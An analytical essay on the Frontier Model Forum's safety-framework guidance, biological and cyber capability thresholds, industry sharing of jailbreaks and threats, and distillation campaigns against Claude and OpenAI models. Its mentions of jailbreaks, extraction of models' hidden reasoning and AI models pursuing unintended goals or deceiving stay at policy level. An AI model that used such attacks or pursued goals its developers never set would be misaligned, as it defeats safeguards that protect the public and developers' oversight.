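The Frontier Model Forum's November 2024 brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, lists five parts. A company should identify the severe risks its models could pose, set thresholds, explain how it will test whether a model has reached them, describe the safeguards it will apply, and say who inside the company is responsible for ensuring this happens. The firmest recommendation is that if a model passes a threshold before the company has effective safeguards, the company should restrict further development and public release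 until it has them. The company still chooses the thresholds and the testing schedule, and many of the recommendations on openness are qualified with "as appropriate".

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Forum's technical report of April 2025, describes three ways to find out what a model can do. Comparing it with an older model that the company has already judged safe takes the fewest resources. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. A more direct method is the "bottleneck assessment", in which experts identify a skill that novices lack and would need to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model supplies it. Simulating much of an attack takes the most resources. Novices work through the steps of a stand-in task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

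The Forum suggests moving from the least demanding method to more demanding ones as it becomes harder to show that a model is safe, but adds that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". This flexibility is sensible for a young science, but it makes it hard to show that a company has fallen short.

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) covers which dangers belong in a framework. A danger should be severe and large in scale, have a credible path to occurring, and cause sudden or irreversible harm, and the model should add to the risk beyond what a search engine already does. The Forum found consensus emerging around weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing goals its developers never intended. Only seven months earlier, it had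 found no broad agreement on which dangers to include besides weapons and cyberattacks.

The June report also describes thresholds in two steps. An "enabling capability threshold" marks the point at which a model could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without extra safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and argues that this should be decided through public debate and not by developers alone.

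The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), also from June, sorts safeguards into five kinds. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, monitor its use and intervene, restrict who gets access, or help governments and others build defences. According to the report, filtering training data can make a model less useful to legitimate scientists, and modest retraining may restore knowledge that developers tried to remove. The Forum recommends several layers of protection but no minimum set, partly because a company that releases a model for anyone to download can't use the same safeguards as one that keeps it on its own servers.

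*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum's last report of that year, covers testing by outsiders. They may check the company's own work, test the model by methods of their own choosing, or lend expertise that the company lacks. The Forum asks that they have independent judgement, relevant knowledge, good security and enough access to do the job. However, it recommends such testing only "where appropriate" and never specifies a case in which a company must arrange it. One passage stretches the term "third party" by allowing "internal assessors" in open-ended testing, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. The Forum presents the report as a description of members' practices because, in its view, no standards existed to prescribe.

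### More dangerous than what?

To judge whether a model adds risk, a company has to compare it with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2023, a 10 percent chance with today's tools and a 13 percent chance with a new model. The new model adds 11 percentage points to the 2023 figure but only 3 to today's. A company that treats an increase of 5 points as significant would add safeguards if it used the 2023 baseline, but not if it used today's.

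Comparing each model with the present also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn release models that each add 3 points to the novice's chances, those chances rise by 15 points without any company crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it may hold back careful companies while careless ones carry on, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

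The Forum did not choose between the two approaches, and its members were divided when it surveyed them in June 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with what was currently available. Anthropic used the resources available in 2023 as its baseline when it assessed a model before adding safeguards. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection. To do so, it had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause, in which it promised to stay more cautious than the competitor and to push for regulation. Google warned that it might adopt some measures only if others did.

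These clauses make each company's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier. As a remedy, the Forum suggested that developers promise to be at least as strict as the current norm and tell one another, or the public, enough about their safeguards to show what that norm is.

### The biosafety threshold of May 2025

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a shared rule in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum intended the threshold mainly as a trigger for more testing or stronger safeguards, because a would-be attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as advice. A company does not have to withhold a model that crosses the threshold.

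The brief names five abilities that would be strong evidence of a crossing, if the model is significantly better at them than existing resources are:

- reasoning about possible biological threats at an expert's level;
- helping someone acquire the materials and equipment;
- helping to design a weapon, for example by troubleshooting laboratory procedures;
- helping to release it;
- carrying out biological research on its own.

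Question sets can measure a model's knowledge, and experts who try to get dangerous help from the model can judge the quality of its ideas. "Uplift studies", which compare people working with and without the model, are best for testing troubleshooting. The Forum advises companies to weigh all the evidence together and not rely on any single test. It gives no rule for how much evidence is enough, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination would be conclusive.

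An appendix quotes the members' thresholds as they stood that month. The table condenses them and takes some comparisons from the Forum's June report.

| Company | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
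| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Significant help with scientific procedures, greatly raising the ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline in the quoted text |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex biological and chemical work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person (high risk) or a low-skilled one (critical risk) | "Meaningful uplift" (high) or significantly lower barriers (critical) | Tools currently available |
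| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |

The companies' thresholds are similar, and the Forum was fair to call this an emerging consensus. But small differences in wording could lead two companies to opposite conclusions about the same model. Amazon's threshold requires that a model help someone produce *and* deploy a weapon, while Anthropic's requires that it help them obtain, produce *or* deploy one. A model useful only for production would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross Amazon's. Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources, not skill, so it could cover a trained virologist with no money. Someone with a general science degree is roughly a "novice" in OpenAI's framework but a "medium-skilled" actor in Microsoft's.

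The biggest gap, which the Forum itself acknowledged, is that companies must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant". The Forum suggested that agreeing on a meaning might be useful, and repeated the suggestion in almost the same words nine months later in its report on cyber risk.

The appendix is also out of date. Anthropic put a new version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect two days after the brief came out, released a third edition in February 2026, and changed one of its weapons thresholds in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section from the company's own safety roadmap, and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Forum has not published a newer comparison of its members' biological thresholds, so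 finding out whether those thresholds have become more similar requires reading six documents that keep changing.

The threshold may also need revision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in July 2026, warned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could gain new abilities when combined with specialised biological software. Testers who examine the agent and the software separately might miss these abilities.

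### A weaker consensus on cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) applies the same method to hacking. It advises companies to map the steps of an attack, state their assumptions about the attacker, find the steps where AI would help most, and update all this as real attackers change their methods. It then reports consensus on two thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can carry out a whole attack without human involvement.

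The members' own wording supports the threshold for unskilled attackers less well than the summary suggests. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled" person, roughly someone with undergraduate training in hacking. The thresholds quoted from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not mention the attacker's skill. Meta's thresholds focus on automated attacks, such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and one of them covers large-scale fraud.

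The Forum also notes that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, even though they could do the most harm. Several thresholds refer to targets that follow security "best practices", but there is little agreement on what those are.

These gaps mattered almost immediately. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Companies then had to decide whether an existing model had crossed a threshold they had set for future models.

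### Where the guidance went

The idea of a framework is older than the Forum's advice on it. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In the same month METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an introduction to the concept, and OpenAI's framework followed by the end of the year. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. The Forum's brief on components came six months later, and its footnotes match each component to the Seoul commitment it came from, so in this case the summit clearly influenced the Forum.

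The dates suggest that METR and two of the Forum's founding members pioneered safety frameworks, although Meserole's introduction to the Forum's annual report credited the Forum with "a key role in pioneering" them. His claim that the Forum's technical reports are the most comprehensive resource on putting frameworks into practice is more plausible.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, looks a lot like the Forum's guidance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, define levels of risk, test their models and apply safeguards. But the structure of both documents could have come from the Seoul commitments and the companies' existing plans. AI developers also took part directly in the consultations on the code, so they could share their ideas with the EU without going through the Forum.

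The code also differs from the Forum's guidance in places. It adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and calls for independent outside testing, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified tester and couldn't find one. A month later, the Forum was still recommending outside tests "where appropriate".

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, required the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a term the Forum had used in June. The shared term is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the law, because Meta had already used it for its own plan. More importantly, the law required developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It did not name the Forum, but the Forum's reports are an obvious place to look for an industry consensus. The law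 also allowed penalties for companies that break their own frameworks, so voluntary guidance could acquire some legal force once a company writes it into its framework, although a company could avoid this by writing a vaguer one.

The Forum has tried more openly to influence technical standards. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered the "consensus" from the Forum's technical reports to NIST, the US standards agency, as material for a standard on AI testing. This doesn't show that NIST changed anything as a result.

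Standards writers can learn from the companies' frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison by researchers from several institutions, found that the frameworks had introduced concrete mechanisms, such as capability thresholds and fixed triggers for testing. It also looked for ways the frameworks and international risk management standards could strengthen each other.

The clearest link is to a planned American standard called INCITS 594. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI)'s *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project will produce a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, and people from industry, government, universities and civil society may take part. ANSI accredits INCITS, the committee in charge. The announcement quotes Meserole in support of the project, and ANSI chose him to moderate a public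 session on it in July. The Forum was plainly involved, but ANSI did not say who proposed the standard or whose text the committee would start from.

The Information Technology Industry Council, the lobbying group to which four of the Forum's members belong, has long sponsored INCITS. Guidance from the Forum, which does not lobby, may therefore become a national standard through a committee sponsored by a lobbying organisation, although this sponsorship does not make the committee's procedure a form of lobbying.

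A standard would have to be more exact than the Forum's guidance so far. An auditor can't check whether a company responded to "significant" uplift unless somebody has defined "significant."

### Does consensus settle at the minimum?

A body that needs the agreement of six competitors may end up recommending only what all six already do. The biosafety brief gives this objection some support. The Forum found full consensus only on help for low-skilled attackers, and this became the core threshold. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had additional thresholds, including some for models that help trained experts or state weapons programmes. The Forum described these as potentially important, and the members with stricter or broader plans kept them.

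The usual reply is that a common minimum raises standards at the weakest companies. This could matter a great deal because many frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. If the Forum can bring the least careful developer up to a decent level, the others have less reason to use those clauses.

The timing only modestly supports the reply. When the Forum published its brief on components in November 2024, only a handful of developers had frameworks. By April 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published theirs, so all six members had one. But six companies outside the Forum had also published frameworks: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The promises made in Seoul probably explain the increase better than Forum membership does.

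Forum members' frameworks look better than outsiders' on content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, including those of all six Forum members but only three of the six outsiders. The frameworks without them were from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The Forum may not deserve credit for this difference, because it admits only companies that have already published safety guidelines, and its members build the most capable models, for which thresholds matter most. METR also recorded only whether each element was present and did not rate its quality.

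Stelling and colleagues did grade the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The scores are for written plans, so they don't show whether companies followed those plans, and other graders might have weighted the criteria differently.

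The gap between 35 and 52 percent suggests that the Forum could answer the objection by collecting the strictest version of each practice that any member follows. It now mostly describes what its members have in common. At least one company would already have shown that each practice in the collection was feasible, and even the best plan could be improved by drawing on it. But the members would have to agree to publish a document that made each of them look deficient somewhere, which may be why they haven't.

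### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's other main product is research grants, which it supports through the AI Safety Fund. The $12 million programme began in late 2023 and is funded by the Forum's four founding companies and by philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum does not list Amazon or Meta among the supporters, and its annual report does not break the total down by donor.

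The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, an average of about $330,000. The recipients worked on biological safety tests, ways to deal with dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI models. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of over $470,000, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

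Between the two rounds, the fund lost its independent manager, the Meridian Institute. The non-profit had run the fund from the start but announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Forum then took over and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. It may well choose good projects, but its board consists of the companies' own representatives, and it now manages a fund for research on those companies' products.

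The fund's best-known product, the Virology Capabilities Test, gives some reassurance on this point, though it dates from Meridian's time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it to find out whether AI models can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Its 322 questions, many built around original photographs and microscope images, test whether someone can work out why a procedure failed. People normally pick up that sort of knowledge by working in a laboratory rather than from textbooks. In the Forum's terms, the test is a bottleneck assessment, because a novice who lacks this knowledge will probably get stuck.

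SecureBio and its collaborators published the results in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts. A written test can't show that a novice with o3 would succeed in a laboratory, and finding that out would take an uplift study. The score was still an alarming result about a product made by one of the fund's donors, and the Forum has promoted the test in its annual report. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get access to the questions.

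A second project shows why publication can be slow. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, used its grant to write about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. In December 2025 the Forum was still withholding the prompts until reviewers decided whether publishing them would be dangerous.

These tests are useful, but the fund is tiny compared with its donors' resources. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, so the fund's entire $12 million would cover roughly two hours of that spending. AI companies, their executives and investors put at least 15 times the fund's total into political groups before the 2026 midterms. Most of Alphabet's research has nothing to do with AI safety, so a fairer comparison would be with what the companies spend on their own safety researchers, but they do not report that separately.

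## The 2025 information-sharing agreement and its use against model copying

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is public, but AI companies also learn things about their models that would help attackers if published. In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with one another. Preparing it took about a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protections the companies needed.

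In the meantime, when Anthropic published several ways of bypassing models' safeguards and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies. Those researchers could have read the publications anyway. The agreement was more ambitious because it also covered information the companies had not published.

### What members may share and how they may use it

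The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse);
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, along with the people responsible and the technical signs that give them away;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

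The Forum says the agreement is narrow in scope and aims to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. Everyday chatbot problems, such as wrong answers, therefore fall outside it. Only member companies receive the information, and the Forum tries to connect the teams at each company that build the technical fixes. It has not said whether every member gets every warning. Because sharing is voluntary, a company can keep a finding to itself without breaking the agreement.

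In a brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum listed nine purposes for which a company may use what it receives:

- detecting threats and gathering intelligence about who is behind them;
- developing safer models, for example by generating training data to fill a known safety gap;
- planning how to respond to incidents;
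- testing models for safety and security risks;
- improving safeguards against known methods of attack;
- doing safety research;
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for strange behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in its own systems.

Suppose a researcher at company A finds a prompt that gets A's model to help with a dangerous pathogen. This is a vulnerability, so A may share it. Engineers at company B try the prompt on their own model, find that it works, strengthen their safeguards and search their records for anyone who has already used it. The list permits all of this, but it does not permit B's sales team to show customers the prompt as proof that A's model is unsafe, or B's engineers to use what they have learned about A's model to improve their own model's general ability in biology.

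These limits are also the clearest protection for intellectual property that the Frontier Model Forum has made public. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not published the agreement or explained how those systems work. The limits are probably hard to enforce, because an engineer cannot forget what they have read about a rival's model, and A would struggle to prove that an improvement in B's product came from a shared warning.

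### What members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any.

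The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, and to build datasets for testing the models. A question about how a virus infects cells, for example, might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. A model that refuses all such questions can't help biologists with them, but one that answers them all may help the attacker.

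In February the Frontier Model Forum hoped to say more about this work later in the year. Judging by their titles, none of the five issue briefs on its publications list from then until the end of July is the promised guidance. The Forum may have decided the guidance was too dangerous to publish, since it had said it wanted to distribute some tools privately for that reason.

Another plan was to let other companies take part, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this and was also exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

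Outsiders can verify almost none of this. By June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three public documents about the agreement, including the original announcement. None of them shows how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly the warnings arrived or which flaws the recipients fixed. Outsiders also can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply most of the information. This matters because, as in the earlier example of repeated sharing, cooperation is harder to sustain when companies can't see who is holding back.

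Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The Forum could publish how many warnings members share each year, how long a warning typically takes to reach other members, and how many warnings lead at least one company to change something. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures. Until the Forum publishes them, outsiders can conclude only that members have exchanged something and that the Forum considers it useful.

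### Sharing, reporting and response

In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum complained that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. In incident response, the developer's staff work under time pressure to close the criminal's account, find out what happened and limit the damage. In incident reporting, the developer then sends a formal notice to a public authority if the law requires it. In information sharing, the developer tells other developers what the criminal's account looked like so that they can watch for similar ones.

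Reporting usually goes from a company to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition, whereas sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and doesn't need an incident to prompt it. The Forum therefore thinks sharing is better for dealing with near misses and early warning signs, which may matter for safety even when nobody has been harmed.

The most contentious advice in the brief is that sharing information should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. The Forum reasons that companies would otherwise share less, and they would have reason to. If a company's lawyers think that a warning to five rivals will also start a government investigation, they will tell the engineers to leave things out or say nothing.

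The companies that receive warnings have a similar problem. California's SB 53 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. It defined such incidents narrowly, but a broader law might require a report whenever a company learned of a serious flaw. If A then warned five other companies, all six could have to report the flaw, and the five recipients might prefer not to be warned.

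The drawback of the advice is that regulators would learn less. Suppose each of the six companies has one near miss of the same kind, and none is serious enough to report to the regulator. If the companies share these incidents with each other, their safety teams can see a pattern that poses a danger to the public, while the officials responsible for dealing with that danger see nothing.

The Forum also has an interest in the answer, because its members would have to file the reports. In the same brief, it called for precise definitions of a reportable incident, input from the reporting companies, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Each request is reasonable, since a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one, but all of them would tend to reduce the companies' reporting burden.

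Aviation shows a way to keep most of the benefits of both voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting. American pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator does not use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Separate rules for reporting accidents apply whether or not the pilot has written to NASA. An AI law could likewise base the duty to report on what happened, so that sharing information with others would neither create nor remove that duty. The Forum's advice is compatible with this arrangement, but it would be more convincing if the Forum had said that sharing should not remove a duty as clearly as it said that sharing should not create one.

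### How one model learns from another

The agreement's best-known use has been against distillation, which means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal workings, including the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, which is less informative, but a student can still learn a lot from enough good answers. How much it learns depends partly on how many answers the outsider can collect and the computing power available for training.

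Distillation is often harmless. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their large models, and some models come with licences that let anyone train on their outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's February brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), calls both practices "authorized". Adversarial distillation is done without such permission, often through hidden or indirect access. The Forum's main objection is that the student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. In its example, a student may become highly skilled at coding while learning little or nothing from the teacher's safety training. The brief does not mention China or lost sales.

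Model copying is hard to detect because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, each method it describes also has legitimate uses. A request for a step-by-step data analysis looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or someone building a training set, so developers have to look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on the same day as the Forum's brief, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

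| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounted for nearly 80 percent of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 1 percent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The exchanges averaged nearly 700 per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily match.

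Anthropic said it had identified the developers with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. It said that distillation on this scale needs such chips, so restricting them also limits copying.

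US security agencies later supported the accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), a September advisory, names the three developers Anthropic accused, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that distillation is central to these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

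The advisory is significant support, but some of its details are odd. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Training on that model would count as authorised distillation under the Forum's definition. These problems are a reason to be careful with the individual claims, but they don't undermine the main finding.

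### The cooperation that Bloomberg reported

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Chinese state media saw the report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

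Sharing helps because a copier can spread its requests across several companies. Suppose each of three developers investigates any group of accounts that sends it 10,000 similar requests in a day. A copier that sends 8,000 a day to each developer collects 24,000 answers without alerting any of them. If the three compare what they have seen, they can recognise a single campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes Chinese developers dividing their work between providers in this way, and recommends that companies share intelligence to expose it.

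The cooperation seems to have been more limited than the headlines suggested. Two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole told Congress that antitrust worries were still keeping members from discussing countermeasures. Members could perhaps tell each other about a suspicious network, but each had to decide alone how to respond.

Copying didn't stop. In June, Tom's Hardware reported on a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. That is well over the total for all three developers in Anthropic's February account. Better detection might explain part of the increase, so the figures don't show that sharing failed. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers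 collected by about 90 to 99 percent.

OpenAI provided a clearer example of how the Forum can help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from users. The company noticed a little of this activity in early July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it involved 15,000 suspicious users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

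OpenAI fixed the flaw that had made the extraction possible. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, other AI models had the same flaw and the company had shared information about the incident with groups including the Forum. The agreement was meant for such warnings, which could let the other companies fix a weakness they might not have known about. CyberScoop did not report when OpenAI had warned them, which could have been in July or in late September.

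### Safety work or protection of revenue?

The safety argument is that a copied model can be as dangerous as the original but easier to misuse. Meserole told Congress that when a copier releases such a model openly, criminals can use its abilities without safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and cyber operations. In October Anthropic reported that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that calls for government action, warns that copied models could have military uses.

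The safety argument against copying is strongest for hacking. Copiers have mostly wanted coding skills, and a model that is good at finding mistakes in software is also good at finding ways to break into it. The argument is weaker as a general claim that copied models lack safeguards, because safeguards depend on what the copier does after training. A Chinese developer that built an equally capable model without copying could leave them out too.

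Distillation mainly helps foreign developers catch up faster. By Meserole's estimates at the June hearing, they have cut their lag behind American developers by eight months to a year. If distillation explained that entire change, which is unlikely, defenders would have lost the same amount of time. That would matter to a hospital that needs to update its computers, but it is a smaller effect than talk of models "without safeguards" suggests.

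The commercial argument against copying is simpler. The companies spend enormous sums building models and recover the money by selling access, and a copier can offer something similar for much less. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the cooperation as a defence of the companies' commercial edge and pricing power. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune before Anthropic sold shares to the public, connected the dispute with Alibaba to whether Anthropic could defend its lead. The security agencies' summary also emphasises proprietary capabilities and American technological leadership, and doesn't mention that copied models may lack safeguards.

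Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusation with its own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic but has no bearing on whether copied models are dangerous. A more serious difficulty is that customers benefit from cheap models, so companies that share information to stop copying may both make the public safer and keep prices higher. Sharing information about a jailbreak, by contrast, benefits almost everyone except the attackers.

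The agreement's own terms are a reasonable test of both arguments. Distillation fits the agreement's categories easily, since a network of fraudulent accounts is a threat involving unauthorised access, and the flaw that OpenAI found is a vulnerability. It fits the broader purpose of protecting public safety less easily. The copied abilities the advisory lists include creative writing and customer service dialogue as well as coding, and a chatbot that has learned customer service is not a threat to national security.

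Under the safety argument, the companies' response fits at least five of the nine permitted uses. They can gather intelligence about copiers, monitor for fake accounts, improve their safeguards and check their own systems for flaws others have found. They can also use shared information for safety research, such as testing which protections copied models lack, which would provide the most important missing evidence for the safety argument.

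Most of these steps would also be allowed if the companies cared only about revenue. The list governs what a company does with information, and a company closes a fake account in the same way whether it wants to prevent cyberattacks or protect sales. The repeated condition that a use must be for "safety and security" would exclude purely commercial uses only if "security" did not include protecting a product from being copied, and the Forum has not made that distinction.

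The list rules out some uses that a company worried about revenue might want. Members could not use shared information to set prices or build a competing feature. Persuading legislators isn't among the nine uses. Anthropic was free to send senators its own data about Alibaba, but using confidential data from OpenAI or Google for that purpose would have gone beyond the list. Only the companies and the Forum could have detected such use.

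The list also does little to protect people outside the companies. A university researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to several models might look like a copier. If one company shares its suspicion and the others act on it, the researcher could lose access to most of the best models at once. The Forum has acknowledged that harmless use can look suspicious, but has not described any way to challenge a mistaken warning.

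Whom the companies choose to warn would be better evidence of their priorities. According to the advisory, Chinese developers also copied Grok, whose maker, xAI, does not belong to the Forum. Leaving xAI out makes little sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because a copier whom the members block can turn to Grok, but it matters much less if the aim is to protect the members' own products. Individual members may already warn xAI privately, since Anthropic has said it shares technical indicators with other AI labs. Including xAI in the Forum's planned trial with non-members would support the safety argument more than another brief on the dangers of distillation.

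## The 2026 antitrust suit and what competitors may agree on

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The Forum is not a defendant, and the alleged agreement goes much further than sharing warnings, but the suit helps to explain the antitrust worries that Meserole described to Congress in June.

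### What the subscribers allege

Most of the alleged deal took place in public on a single day, according to an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

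The plaintiffs say the coordination began to form in July, when senior employees of several labs signed a joint statement. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the US. They argue that slower progress will make their subscriptions worth less. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, but they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents this as the safer position and says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

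No ruling in the case had become public by early December. The companies would normally start by asking the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the alleged facts would not break the law even if true.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

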